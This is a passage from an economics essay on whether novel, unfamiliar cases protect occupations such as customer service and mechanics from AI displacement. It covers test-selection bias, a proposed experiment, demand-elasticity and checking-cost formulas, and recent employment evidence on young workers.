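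Kwa and colleagues found that, after adjusting for task length, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Models were improving at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks. These results cover models up to early 2025, so the 8-point difference may no longer hold, but the method would work just as well on current models.

The score does not isolate novelty because it adds all the features together. A task with a novel situation and two other features scores 3, the same as a familiar task with three other features. An analyst could estimate a separate effect for each feature, but novel situations probably tend to come with unclear goals and missing information, so separating their effects would take many more tasks. The tasks also had fairly few of these features. They averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues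 estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

### How work gets into a test

To include a piece of work in a test, somebody has to write instructions for it, gather the necessary files and decide what counts as a good result. Each step favours familiar work, because people find it easier to write instructions for a job they have done before and to grade one when they know what the answer should look like. When a fault is new, the hardest part of fixing it may be finding out which files matter, and a tester who supplies the right files has already done that part.

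The tests described above all filter work in this way. GDPval gives the model the full context in its instructions. The MIT researchers dropped instances that evaluators found unrepresentative. Mazeika and colleagues required every project to be self-contained. Upwork's index of human and AI productivity used 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed and clients had accepted, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. This excluded jobs that the client abandoned, or redefined halfway through because nobody knew what was possible.

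Epoch AI compares this to searching under a streetlight, because researchers mostly track progress on the clean, closed-ended tasks that they can easily measure. A simple calculation shows which conclusions this distorts most. Suppose that 12% of an occupation's cases are novel and that AI succeeds on 90% of familiar cases and 50% of novel ones. A familiar case has a 50% chance of being suitable for a test, and a novel case has a 10% chance. (The numbers are invented.)

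| | All cases in the job | Cases in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that are novel | 12% | 2.7% |
| AI's success rate | 85% | 89% |
| Share of AI's failures that involve novel cases | 41% | 12% |

The test's success rate is only slightly too high. But novelty is involved in two-fifths of the failures on the job, and anyone judging from the test's failures would conclude that it hardly matters. The lack of obvious novelty among the failures in these tests is therefore weak evidence against premise 1.

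Selection can also favor unfamiliar work. Kan and colleagues chose difficult fields on purpose, Ho picked tasks he expected to be hard for AI, and Epoch drops tasks once AI has mastered them. Packaged work can also be unfamiliar, since a client may hire a freelancer because the project is unusual. Without ratings of novelty, nobody can tell how these effects balance out in a particular test.

### An experiment on randomly chosen cases

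A better test would sample from all the work in an occupation. For a telephone company's support desk, researchers could draw cases at random from the last three months of its log, including calls that representatives transferred or customers gave up on. For each case, they would restore the customer's messages, the account, and the knowledge base as they were when the case arrived. They would have to remove articles added later, because one might contain the solution.

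Two or three experienced representatives who hadn't handled a case would then rate its novelty, from 0 if an existing article settles it as written to 4 if nothing in the record helps. They could practise on agreed examples first, as in the protocol for eliciting a novelty share. They must not know how the AI did, because people who have just seen an AI fail will be tempted to call the case unusual. The raters would also rate the case separately for length, missing information, number of requests and clarity.

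Next, an AI system and a representative who is new to the case would both attempt it. Other experts would grade the two answers without knowing which was which or how novel the raters thought the case was. The researchers could then plot the AI system's success and the representatives' success against the novelty rating.

The plot alone could be misleading, because novel cases also tend to take longer. The invented results below come from 400 cases, with ratings of 3 or 4 counted as novel.

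| | Familiar cases solved by AI | Novel cases solved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Short cases | 270 of 300 (90%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Long cases | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All cases | 300 of 350 (86%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |

Among cases of similar length, novelty lowers the AI's success rate by 10 percentage points. The gap across all cases is 30 points because most of the novel cases are long, and the AI fails more often on long cases. Missing information could exaggerate the effect of novelty in the same way, and an employer could supply that information by connecting the AI to another database.

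If one case in eight is novel, a sample of 400 would include only about 50 novel cases, too few to reliably measure the difference between the AI's performance on novel and familiar cases. The standard error on a 10-point difference would be about 7 or 8 points, compared with about 3.5 for a sample of 400 novel and 400 familiar cases. To find 400 novel cases, the representatives would need to rate about 3,200 cases, though the AI would only have to attempt 800 of them. The researchers could also use the 3,200 ratings to estimate the share of work that is novel, weighting each case by the time it took.

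The main practical difficulty is that a customer's later messages depend on the earlier replies. If the AI asks a question that the original representative didn't, the log won't contain the customer's answer. Researchers could grade only the diagnosis and the first reply, or they could test the AI on live cases, with a representative approving each message before it is sent. Live tests would be slower, but they would include the work of finding out what the customer wants.

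As in the test with altered tickets, the AI's results need to be compared with people's. The novelty share identifies work that favours people only if the AI's performance falls more steeply than theirs as cases become more novel. If the AI performs equally well on novel and familiar cases, even a large novelty share has little bearing on which of the desk's cases the AI can handle.

For industrial mechanics, the cases could come from the record of jobs suggested alongside the elicitation protocol, if each entry also included the error codes, the operator's account, a recording of the machine and the actual cause. An AI system and a second mechanic could then each try to identify the cause from the codes, account and recording. This would test only diagnosis, but diagnosis probably involves most of the novelty in a mechanic's work.

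## How a novelty share enters a displacement forecast

Suppose an experiment of this kind showed that 20% of a support desk's working time goes to novel cases, and that AI could handle everything else. The desk would lose 80% of its jobs only if customers wanted exactly as much support as before, nobody spent time checking the AI's work, and the novelty share stayed at 20%. A change in demand for support can affect the forecast more than even a large error in the novelty share.

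### Prices and demand

Let N be the novelty share, and suppose that AI does the rest of the work for free. The labour needed for each unit of output then falls to N times its old level. If labour is the employer's only cost and the price follows cost, the price falls by the same proportion. How much more people buy depends on the elasticity of demand, e. If e is constant, sales rise to N^(−e) times their old level. Employment is labour per unit multiplied by the number of units, so relative to its old level it becomes

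N × N^(−e) = N^(1−e)

With N = 0.2, employment falls to 45% of its old level if e is 0.5, stays the same if e is 1, and rises to 224% if e is 1.5. The forecast that 80% of jobs will disappear corresponds to an e of zero, where lower prices don't increase demand.

An error in N also carries through to the forecast. If e is 0.5 and N is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.4, employment could end up at 22% to 63% of its old level. If e is 1.5, a lower novelty share means more jobs, because the price falls further. So the novelty share alone doesn't determine whether employment will rise or fall.

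N should also exclude novel cases that AI can handle. If AI could handle half of the novel cases, N would be 10% instead of 20%, and employment with e = 0.5 would fall to 32%.

Using two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars, Bessen (2019), in *Automation and jobs*, found that automation first increased employment because demand was highly elastic, then reduced it once demand was satiated. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, also by Bessen, adds that all three industries had strong job growth during many decades of very rapid productivity growth. People with few clothes will buy more when cloth becomes cheap, but they may stop once their wardrobes are full. A constant elasticity is therefore a poor assumption when prices fall a long way. The 224% figure requires customers to buy eleven times as much as before.

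Demand for customer service is probably much less elastic than that, because customers seldom buy support on its own. Suppose support makes up 5% of the cost of a phone contract. Cutting the cost of support by 80% then lowers the cost of the contract by 4%. If the elasticity of demand for contracts is 1.5, the company sells about 6% more of them, and support employment falls to 21% of its old level, compared with 20% if demand had not responded.

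The company could also spend some of the savings on better support, such as answering every call within a minute. But extra calls create work for people only if some of those calls are novel. More calls about the same products would mostly repeat known problems, so the formula probably overstates employment when e is high.

### The cost of checking

The model also assumes that somebody or something can recognise which cases are novel. If the AI system can't, people have to check its answers. Let v be the time it takes to check an automated case, as a fraction of the time the case used to take. The labour needed per unit of output is then

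N + (1 − N)v

and employment is this amount raised to the power 1 − e.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure the time AI saves, gives a possible value for v, based on the GDPval tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues released. An expert takes 404 minutes on these tasks, and a grader takes 109. If grading takes about as long as an employer's review would, v is 27%. Even an instant AI that never made a mistake could then speed up the work by a factor of only 3.7, unless reviewing became faster too.

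The table shows employment relative to its old level, with and without this amount of checking.

| Novelty share | e = 0.5, no checking | e = 0.5, v = 27% | e = 1.5, no checking | e = 1.5, v = 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 55% | 447% | 181% |
| 20% | 45% | 64% | 224% | 155% |
| 40% | 63% | 75% | 158% | 133% |

Checking makes the forecast less sensitive to the novelty share. With e = 0.5, the range narrows from 22–63% to 55–75%. When only 5% of the work is novel, over four-fifths of the remaining labour is checking, so a forecaster would learn more from measuring how long checking takes than from improving the estimate of N.

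Failed drafts add further work. *Counting the Bandages* notes that graders preferred GPT-5's version to the expert's 39% of the time. If an expert reviews every draft and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average task takes about 360 minutes instead of 404, which is only 1.12 times as fast. Redoing all 61% is a harsh assumption, since a draft can be usable without being better than an expert's, and newer models do better than GPT-5. But the calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every mistake.

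Recognising novel cases is valuable mostly because it can let people skip checking the familiar ones. With N = 20% and v = 27% again, if nobody can tell which cases are novel, people check every answer and then redo the novel ones, which takes 47% of the old labour. Sending the novel cases straight to people while still checking the rest lowers this only to 42%. If the AI system flags novel cases reliably enough for people to stop checking familiar ones, the figure drops to 20%. But if the system misses a tenth of the novel cases, 2% of the work goes out unchecked.

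Some work is also much easier to check than other work. A representative can compare a proposed refund with the order in a few seconds. A mechanic who wants to check an AI's diagnosis may have to open the machine, which could take as long as making the diagnosis.

### Productivity and wages across the economy

Economists who forecast the effects of AI on the whole economy also have to decide how much work it can do. Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates the growth of total factor productivity, or output from given amounts of labour and capital. It multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 13% on 5% of all work, productivity would rise by 0.65%. Acemoglu estimates a rise of at most 0.66% over ten years.

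Acemoglu then lowers this estimate to less than 0.53%, because the early evidence on AI comes from tasks that are easy to learn. In hard-to-learn tasks, the right decision depends on many details of the context, and there is no objective measure of success for the AI to learn from.

Hard-to-learn work and novel work overlap but are not the same. Calming a customer whose second replacement kettle has arrived broken is hard to learn in this sense, though such complaints are common. A new software fault may have no precedent, yet anyone can test whether a fix works. The distinction therefore fits the evidence that AI does best where answers are easy to check. The forecast rests on studies of early AI systems, and its method suits small changes better than the large ones that newer systems might bring.

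In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what happens to wages as AI approaches the ability to do everything people can. They divide work into "atomistic" tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by the computation a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, perhaps because the brain's computing capacity is finite, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. If there is no maximum and enough very complex tasks remain, wages can rise forever.

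Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) identifies the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between them.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Their share shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | Grow by roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
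| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages can collapse while people still have tasks that machines can't do. In the model, labour earns more than capital only while the share of tasks reserved for people is larger than L/(K + L), where L and K are the amounts of labour and capital. Below that share, there are too few of these tasks to occupy everyone, so some people have to compete directly with machines.

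In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as the share of tasks reserved for people shrinks from roughly 17% to 9%. An estimate that put this share between 5% and 40% would therefore be consistent with both very high wages and collapsed ones.

The speed of automation matters too, because investment in new capital makes labour scarcer again. With the parameter values in the simulations, Korinek and Suh's formula implies that wages eventually collapse if the share of tasks reserved for people shrinks by more than 18% a year. This assumes that task complexity has no maximum, so people never run out of tasks.

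But complexity is different from novelty. Korinek and Suh assume that atomistic tasks never change and that new kinds of work only recombine them. Prompt engineering, for instance, combines deciding what one wants, describing it, reading the result and choosing whether to try again, all of which people did before chatbots existed. At this level of detail, hardly any customer's problem is new. If AI could do all the atomistic tasks and combine them, it could take over new kinds of work as soon as they appeared. In this model, novelty protects workers only if handling it takes more computation than machines can supply.

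### Who handles the exceptions

Novel cases also have to reach someone who can solve them. In Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), finding the right expert for each problem is costly, so firms have production workers learn the most common or easiest problems and pass the exceptional or harder ones to specialists. Support centres with first- and second-line staff work in much the same way.

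Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to this model. Let z be the share of problems that a worker can solve alone, and h the time a specialist spends on each request for help, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a case. One specialist can then support

1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. If representatives solve 88% of cases alone and each request takes the specialist half as long as a whole case takes a representative, one specialist supports about 17 of them. An AI system with the same knowledge as the representatives could replace all 17. The desk would handle as many cases as before with one person in 18, even though 12% of the cases still went to a human.

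The effect on other workers depends on the AI's level of knowledge. If its knowledge is about equal to the workers', it takes over routine cases, and the best of the remaining workers move into specialist roles. This benefits the most knowledgeable people and hurts the least knowledgeable. If its knowledge is equal to the specialists', the weakest specialists move down into routine work, and the least knowledgeable workers gain because expert help becomes cheap.

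These results apply to AI that can work on its own. If it can only advise, the least knowledgeable workers benefit most, as new agents did in the experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. But total output is then lower than when AI works on its own, so an employer may not want to keep AI in an advisory role.

Nobody becomes unemployed in the main version of Ide and Talamàs's model, because it assumes there is more work available than people and AI together can do. They also consider an economy with so much computing power that the work runs out. In that version, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and the most knowledgeable people specialise in the problems it can't solve. The second version is probably the better guide to a single occupation, where work is limited. A support desk, for example, has only as many cases as its customers bring. However, the people who lose their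 jobs could find work in other occupations.

The model also ranks everyone on one scale of knowledge, so a specialist can solve everything a worker can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption. In its model, AI has more knowledge than people in one area and less in another, and together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone. An AI system might have information on every error code a router can produce, while the representative knows that builders cut through a cable in the customer's street that morning. Passing exceptions up from AI to a person is too simple for such cases, because the solution requires knowledge from both.

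### Where the difficult step falls

So far, people keep the work they do better than AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show why an employer might give some of that work to AI anyway. They treat production as a series of steps in a fixed order. AI can do several steps in a row as a "chain", and a person checks only the last result. If the result is wrong, the AI repeats the chain. The expected human time is the time for one check divided by the chance that every step succeeds.

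One of their examples has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, a person should do the first two by hand and let AI do the third, with a check. This takes 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4 units of time. If AI does all three and a person checks only the final result, the expected time falls to 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. A forecaster would therefore be wrong to count the second step as safe from automation, even though AI fails at it 70% of the time and a person would be quicker.

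This example assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, which may well be false for novel cases. A 30% success rate could mean that AI always succeeds on three cases in ten and never on the other seven, so retrying would not help. If people made one attempt with the chain and did every failed case by hand, the expected time would be about 33 units, and most of the saving would disappear. The example also assumes that the person can tell from the final result that an earlier step went wrong.

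The order of the steps also matters, even when the share of difficult work stays the same. In another example, a job has two steps that are fairly easy for AI and two that are hard. When easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest way to do the job uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. When the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24.

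In a customer service call, diagnosing the problem usually comes after opening the account and before making the correction, so it splits the easier steps into two groups that may each need their own check. If the company's software diagnosed the problem before the call began, AI could do the remaining steps as one chain. Two support desks with the same novelty share could therefore have very different staffing needs.

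Demirer and colleagues find some evidence for this in records of how people use Claude. AI tends to do consecutive steps. When workflows have the same share of AI-exposed steps, AI does fewer of those steps in the workflows where they are scattered. For most occupations, the researchers had to use a language model to put O\*NET's tasks in order, but they found similar patterns in business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

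The model also implies that gradual improvement in AI can have sudden effects. In a two-step example, raising AI quality from 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't change which step the AI does. At about 0.92, it becomes cheaper to have the AI do both steps as a chain, so the employer hands over the second step too. A straight-line forecast from the earlier trend would miss this change.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

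Automation may also change who can do the jobs that remain. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two occupations that both did a lot of routine work 40 years ago. Computers took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, such as filing and basic arithmetic. Wages for the remaining, more expert work rose 39%, while employment fell 32%. For inventory clerks, computers took over the more expert tasks, such as calculating prices. More people could then do the job, so employment rose 175% and wages fell 13%.

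Autor and Thompson measured the expertise required in 303 American occupations by how specialised the vocabulary in their task descriptions was. Between 1980 and 2018, wages rose by 18% when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation. Employment tended to move in the opposite direction, because fewer applicants qualify for a harder job. Losing tasks separately tends to lower both wages and employment.

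If AI takes over familiar calls and leaves representatives with unfamiliar faults, customer service could change as accounting did, employing fewer people with more technical knowledge and better pay. But if engineers handle the unfamiliar faults and representatives mainly reassure customers while AI looks up the answers, the job could become easier to enter and worse paid. Both outcomes are possible with the same overall share of novel cases. Novel cases also don't always require expertise, since a representative may be able to answer a new question just by reading the product's box.

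People with the same job title may fare differently too. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) estimate a model in which workers differ in their skills and each occupation combines several kinds of task. When AI automates one task, workers spend more time on the others. In exposed office jobs, people who are best at processing information leave and earn less, while those who are best at dealing with customers stay and earn more. Workers from other occupations can also gain by moving in, if the need to process information had kept them out.

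An occupation can have high turnover that its total employment figure doesn't show. Even if demand grew enough to keep the number of customer service jobs constant, the representatives who lost their jobs might not get the new ones.

### How novel cases become familiar

The novelty share also changes with time, because a novel case becomes an example once somebody has solved and recorded it. Let d be the share of novel work that becomes familiar in a year, and let a be the new kinds of work that arrive, as a share of all work. Then

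N(next year) = (1 − d)N + a

Here N has to be a share of all the work, including what AI does, because a share of only the human work would rise whenever AI took over familiar cases.

Suppose N starts at 20%, and each year half of the novel work becomes familiar while new kinds of case add 2 percentage points. The novelty share falls to 12% after one year, 8% after two and 6% after three, then settles at a/d, or 4%. With e = 0.5 and no checking, employment would fall from 45% to 20% of its pre-AI level. A forecast based only on the initial novelty share would predict more than twice as many jobs as remained in the end.

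A novelty share can hold steady while old problems are solved and new ones replace them. A desk with a share of 12% might turn half of its novel work into routine work each year (d = 50%) while new kinds of problems add 6 percentage points (a = 6). AI could raise d, because every copy of a system can use a new solution as soon as it is in the knowledge base, whereas people have to find and learn it. If d rose to 90%, the novelty share would settle at 6.7%. AI could also raise a, for example by helping companies launch products or update software more often. If a doubled as well, the share would settle at 13%.

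A support centre could estimate both numbers from its tickets. It could go through the log in order and measure how much time went to problems that were the first of their kind, which gives a. It could then check how many of these problems had a usable article by the following year, which gives d. Some problems would never get an article. For example, a fault that affects one customer with an unusual combination of old equipment may not be worth writing up, because nobody expects to see it again.

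Mechanics may have a lower d if their repair logs leave out how they found the fault. A problem that one mechanic had solved would then still be new to everyone else, including any AI system.

If AI remains bad at unfamiliar work, many people might make a living by producing examples for it. They would solve each new kind of problem first, and AI would then handle the repeats almost for free. How many people this could employ depends on how often problems recur and how many examples the AI needs. If a problem occurs M times and people have to solve it k times before AI can take over, they do k/M of the work.

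| Situation | Times the problem occurs | Times people solve it | Share of the work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI learns from one example that all companies share | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| AI needs 200 examples | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| 50 companies each keep one example to themselves | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

(The numbers are invented.) Work on new problems could employ many people only if AI learned slowly, problems seldom recurred or companies refused to share their solutions. Large language models still need far more text than a person does to learn a language, which suggests that AI does learn slowly. But AI needn't learn every new problem from human examples. GPT-6.2 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 by playing them. As models improve at this, k, the number of human examples they need, should fall, and for some problems it will reach zero. That would probably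 happen gradually and at different times in different kinds of work.

The people who produce the examples may also come from other occupations. Autor and Thompson expect AI to create new kinds of expertise, but they note that this usually benefits different workers than those whose skills have lost value. A telephone company might hire engineers to document new faults while cutting representatives.

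Representatives who do get this work would have a reason to do it badly, since every good article they write removes some of their future work. If they stopped recording solutions, d would fall and the measured novelty share would rise, even though customers' problems were no newer. An employer who wants the examples may therefore have to pay representatives for writing them, separately from answering calls.

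## Whether the measures match what has happened to jobs

Nobody has published novelty shares for a large set of occupations, so economists can't yet check them against employment. They have checked measures that overlap with novelty, such as indices of routine work and ratings of AI exposure. These tests show which jobs have shrunk, but they give little evidence about whether novelty protected the others.

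### How earlier forecasts turned out

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation with employment growth in 701 American occupations from 2013 to 2018. Frey and Osborne hadn't tried to predict actual job losses, so Coelli and Borland tested only whether occupations with higher probabilities grew more slowly. They ran the same test on the routine task intensity index and on the classification of work as routine or non-routine and cognitive or manual.

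| What they used to predict growth | Result | Variation in growth explained |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probability | Growth 6.6 points lower at a probability of 1 than at 0 | 2.4% |
| Routine task intensity | Slower growth in more routine occupations | 5.3% |
| The four groups | Growth 10.7 points lower in routine cognitive than in non-routine cognitive work | 8.2% |
| The four groups and the probability | The probability's effect shrinks to 2.7 points, which could be chance | 8.4% |

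Routine cognitive occupations (here, office and sales jobs) grew by about 1% over the five years, while the other three groups grew by 11–12%. Frey and Osborne's probability of automation added almost nothing to what an occupation's group already predicted about its growth. Some of the probabilities were far off. Personal care aides, for example, had a high probability of automation, yet their number nearly doubled to over 2 million.

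*Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the technology think tank ITIF, extends the comparison to 2021. It reports a correlation of 0.26 between predicted risk and job loss, which means predicted risk accounts for about 7% of the variation in job loss. Employment of insurance underwriters, one of the occupations with the highest predicted risk, grew by 16.4%.

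The routine measures therefore did better, but this only modestly supports the theory behind them. The theory predicted that routine manual work would shrink too, but it grew about as fast as non-routine work. Coelli and Borland also assigned whole groups of occupations to each category, so anything that hurt offices and shops in those years, such as online shopping, would make the routine category look like a good predictor. These results don't test novelty, because the measures define a routine task as one with explicit rules.

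Workers' own ratings of how automated their jobs are don't provide a better benchmark. In *Predicting Job Automation*, Sampson compared these ratings in the 2011 and 2023 releases of O\*NET. Of the 397 jobs with recent data, workers rated 243 as less automated than before and only 151 as more automated. It is hard to believe that most jobs became less automated in those years. Workers may stop noticing machines they are used to, or they may describe only the tasks they still do themselves.

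### Young workers since 2022

The best-known evidence from the AI period is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow millions of American workers up to September 2025. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of experienced workers was stable. The losses were mainly in occupations where people have Claude do tasks for them rather than help with them.

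The August 2026 update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) added data up to June 2026 and switched to a simpler comparison. Since November 2022, employment at ages 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and risen by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in the data for July 2025.

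Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Industrial machinery mechanics are in the middle fifth, where young people's employment grew about as fast as in the least exposed fifth.

How people use AI matters more for employment than how much they use it. Employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, and 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, when an occupation's use of Claude was one standard deviation more automating. Workers over 40 showed no clear difference.

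### Is it because their work resembles written examples?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge. Recent graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little practical experience. Their suggestion is close to premise 1, since AI training data contains much of what people have written.

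A language model read descriptions of 7,514 job titles and rated how much each job relies on codified and on tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified ratings, and older people's grew faster in those with high tacit ratings. After controlling for the share of workers with degrees, the result for codified knowledge was no longer statistically significant, but the result for tacit knowledge remained significant.

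This is the closest thing to a test of novelty in employment data, but it is a loose one. The instructions to the model list "solving novel, ill-defined problems" as a sign of tacit knowledge, along with mechanical knowledge and customer service. A job can therefore get a high tacit rating even if most of its cases are familiar.

The ratings also don't distinguish between younger and older workers in the same job. Employers may well give a 23-year-old representative easier calls than a 45-year-old one, but payroll records don't show which calls each worker handled. Without that information, researchers can't tell whether young workers fared worse because their cases were more familiar.

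A simpler explanation for the age pattern is that employers mostly cut back by hiring less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign that exposed young workers left or lost their jobs more often than others. A support desk with 100 representatives, 20 of them under 26, might cut ten posts by not filling entry-level vacancies. Employment of under-26s could then fall by half while the desk's total employment falls by a tenth, even if everyone there does identical work.

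In the earlier experiment with customer support agents, the AI assistant greatly helped new agents and did almost nothing for experienced ones. Employers could have responded by hiring more beginners, who now needed less experience to do the job well. Judging by the payroll data, this effect seems to have been too weak to offset whatever was reducing entry-level hiring.

### Other explanations for the gap

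Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed. One alternative explanation is higher interest rates, which started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. However, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI only fell from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

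Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation makes much more difference, halving the gap to about 9 points. This control removes part of AI's effect if degrees mainly indicate the sort of knowledge that AI has learned from text, but the smaller figure is closer to the truth if the pandemic damaged students' education or something else reduced demand for graduates.

The trend also began before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones had risen about 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020, and it has since fallen by about 30 points. The end of the pandemic boom can explain the first 13 points of the fall, but not the remaining 17.

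Two further checks weaken the original result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their August 2025 method, which compares workers within firms, to the revised data, and the estimated fall for the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (roughly per cent). The smaller figure could easily be due to chance, although the estimate for the next most exposed fifth remained large. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, but differ widely for education, health and public administration.

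Government payroll records give more support. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, Tucker finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy. Hiring dropped immediately, even though few employers could have automated much work with the ChatGPT of early 2023. Either employers hired less because they expected better AI, or something else changed at the same time.

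Remote work is another possible explanation, since experienced staff may find it harder to train beginners they seldom meet. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis on the ADP data, AI exposure remained important and remote work became less so. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) instead attributes much of young graduates' difficulty to a low rate of hiring.

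AI has probably caused some of the gap, since the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked and is largest where people use AI to automate tasks. But the plausible range for AI's contribution is wide, and the case that novelty explains who was spared is even weaker.

### The government's exposure categories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) on 27 August with its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. According to TechInformed, the bureau combined five outside measures. Three estimate what AI could do, and two record what people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. The bureau then rated occupations' exposure as low, moderate, high or very high relative to one another.

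The top category contains 206 occupations, including customer service representatives and web developers. The bureau projects that employment will fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs, for the representatives and grow by nearly 4% for the developers. It warns that the categories are not forecasts and don't distinguish between automating work and assisting with it.

Projected growth in exposed occupations differs more clearly by education. In the previous projections, for 2024 to 2034, the most exposed occupations that usually require a degree were projected to grow by 7.2%, while those that require no more than high school were projected to shrink by 3.6%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research*.

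The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections can't serve as an independent test of exposure scores because they are partly based on such scores. According to the bureau's slides, its staff used two published sets of scores to identify the occupations that generative AI was likely to affect.

The scores look weaker when compared with actual employment. The economist Gad Levanon compared two widely used exposure measures with federal data for 2025 and found that one had a correlation of +0.28 with employment growth, meaning that occupations it rated as more exposed tended to grow faster. Clerical and sales jobs fell sharply while much professional and managerial work grew, even though both measures rate many professional jobs as at least as exposed as clerical ones. Employment followed a similar pattern from 2013 to 2018, before chatbots could do much of either kind of work.

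### Customer service and the wider labour market

The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald. The government expects the occupation to lose slightly more jobs than that, or 5%, over the following ten years. If employment kept falling by 4.8% a year, it would be down 39% after a decade.

Even a fall of that size wouldn't be enough to work out the occupation's novelty share, because very different shares can produce similar falls. With a demand elasticity of 0.5 in the earlier formula, employment drops to about 60% of its old level if 12% of the work is novel and checking a familiar case takes 27% as long as handling it used to, and to 63% if 40% of the work is novel and nobody checks the familiar cases. Some of the decline may also have causes other than large language models, such as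 companies moving support work abroad or adding older kinds of automated telephone system.

Customer service has done much worse than most exposed jobs. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports on 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that the government had flagged as exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 0.2%, or roughly 20,000 jobs, in the year to May 2025, while overall employment rose by 0.8%. Customer service representatives alone lost more than six times that number of jobs, so the other 17 occupations combined must have grown. Much of that growth came from medical secretaries.

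Any displacement is still hard to see across the whole economy. Total non-farm employment grew by 3.1% between November 2022 and June 2026, according to official figures cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In the ADP data, hiring and departures have slowed since 2022 in both more and less exposed occupations.

Job openings show a larger difference between occupations. The Daily Herald reports that Goldman Sachs economists found openings have fallen below pre-pandemic levels in occupations where AI can substitute for workers, and have fallen more gradually in other occupations. This fits the payroll data, where most of the change comes from reduced hiring.

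### A regression that would isolate novelty

Customer service representatives and web developers have the same exposure category and opposite projections. Novelty might explain the difference, but so might education or demand. To separate novelty from exposure, a researcher could estimate

gᵢ = a + bEᵢ + cNᵢ + k(Eᵢ × Nᵢ) + error

where gᵢ is employment growth in occupation i, Eᵢ is its exposure to AI and Nᵢ is its novelty share, both from 0 to 1. The product term allows the effect of exposure to depend on how much of the work is novel.

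| Coefficient | If negative | If about zero | If positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| b: exposure, where no work is novel | AI reduces employment in familiar work | No visible effect on familiar work | Extra demand outweighs the labour saved |
| c: novelty, where AI has no use | Novel work was declining for other reasons | Novelty matters only through AI | Novel work was growing for other reasons |
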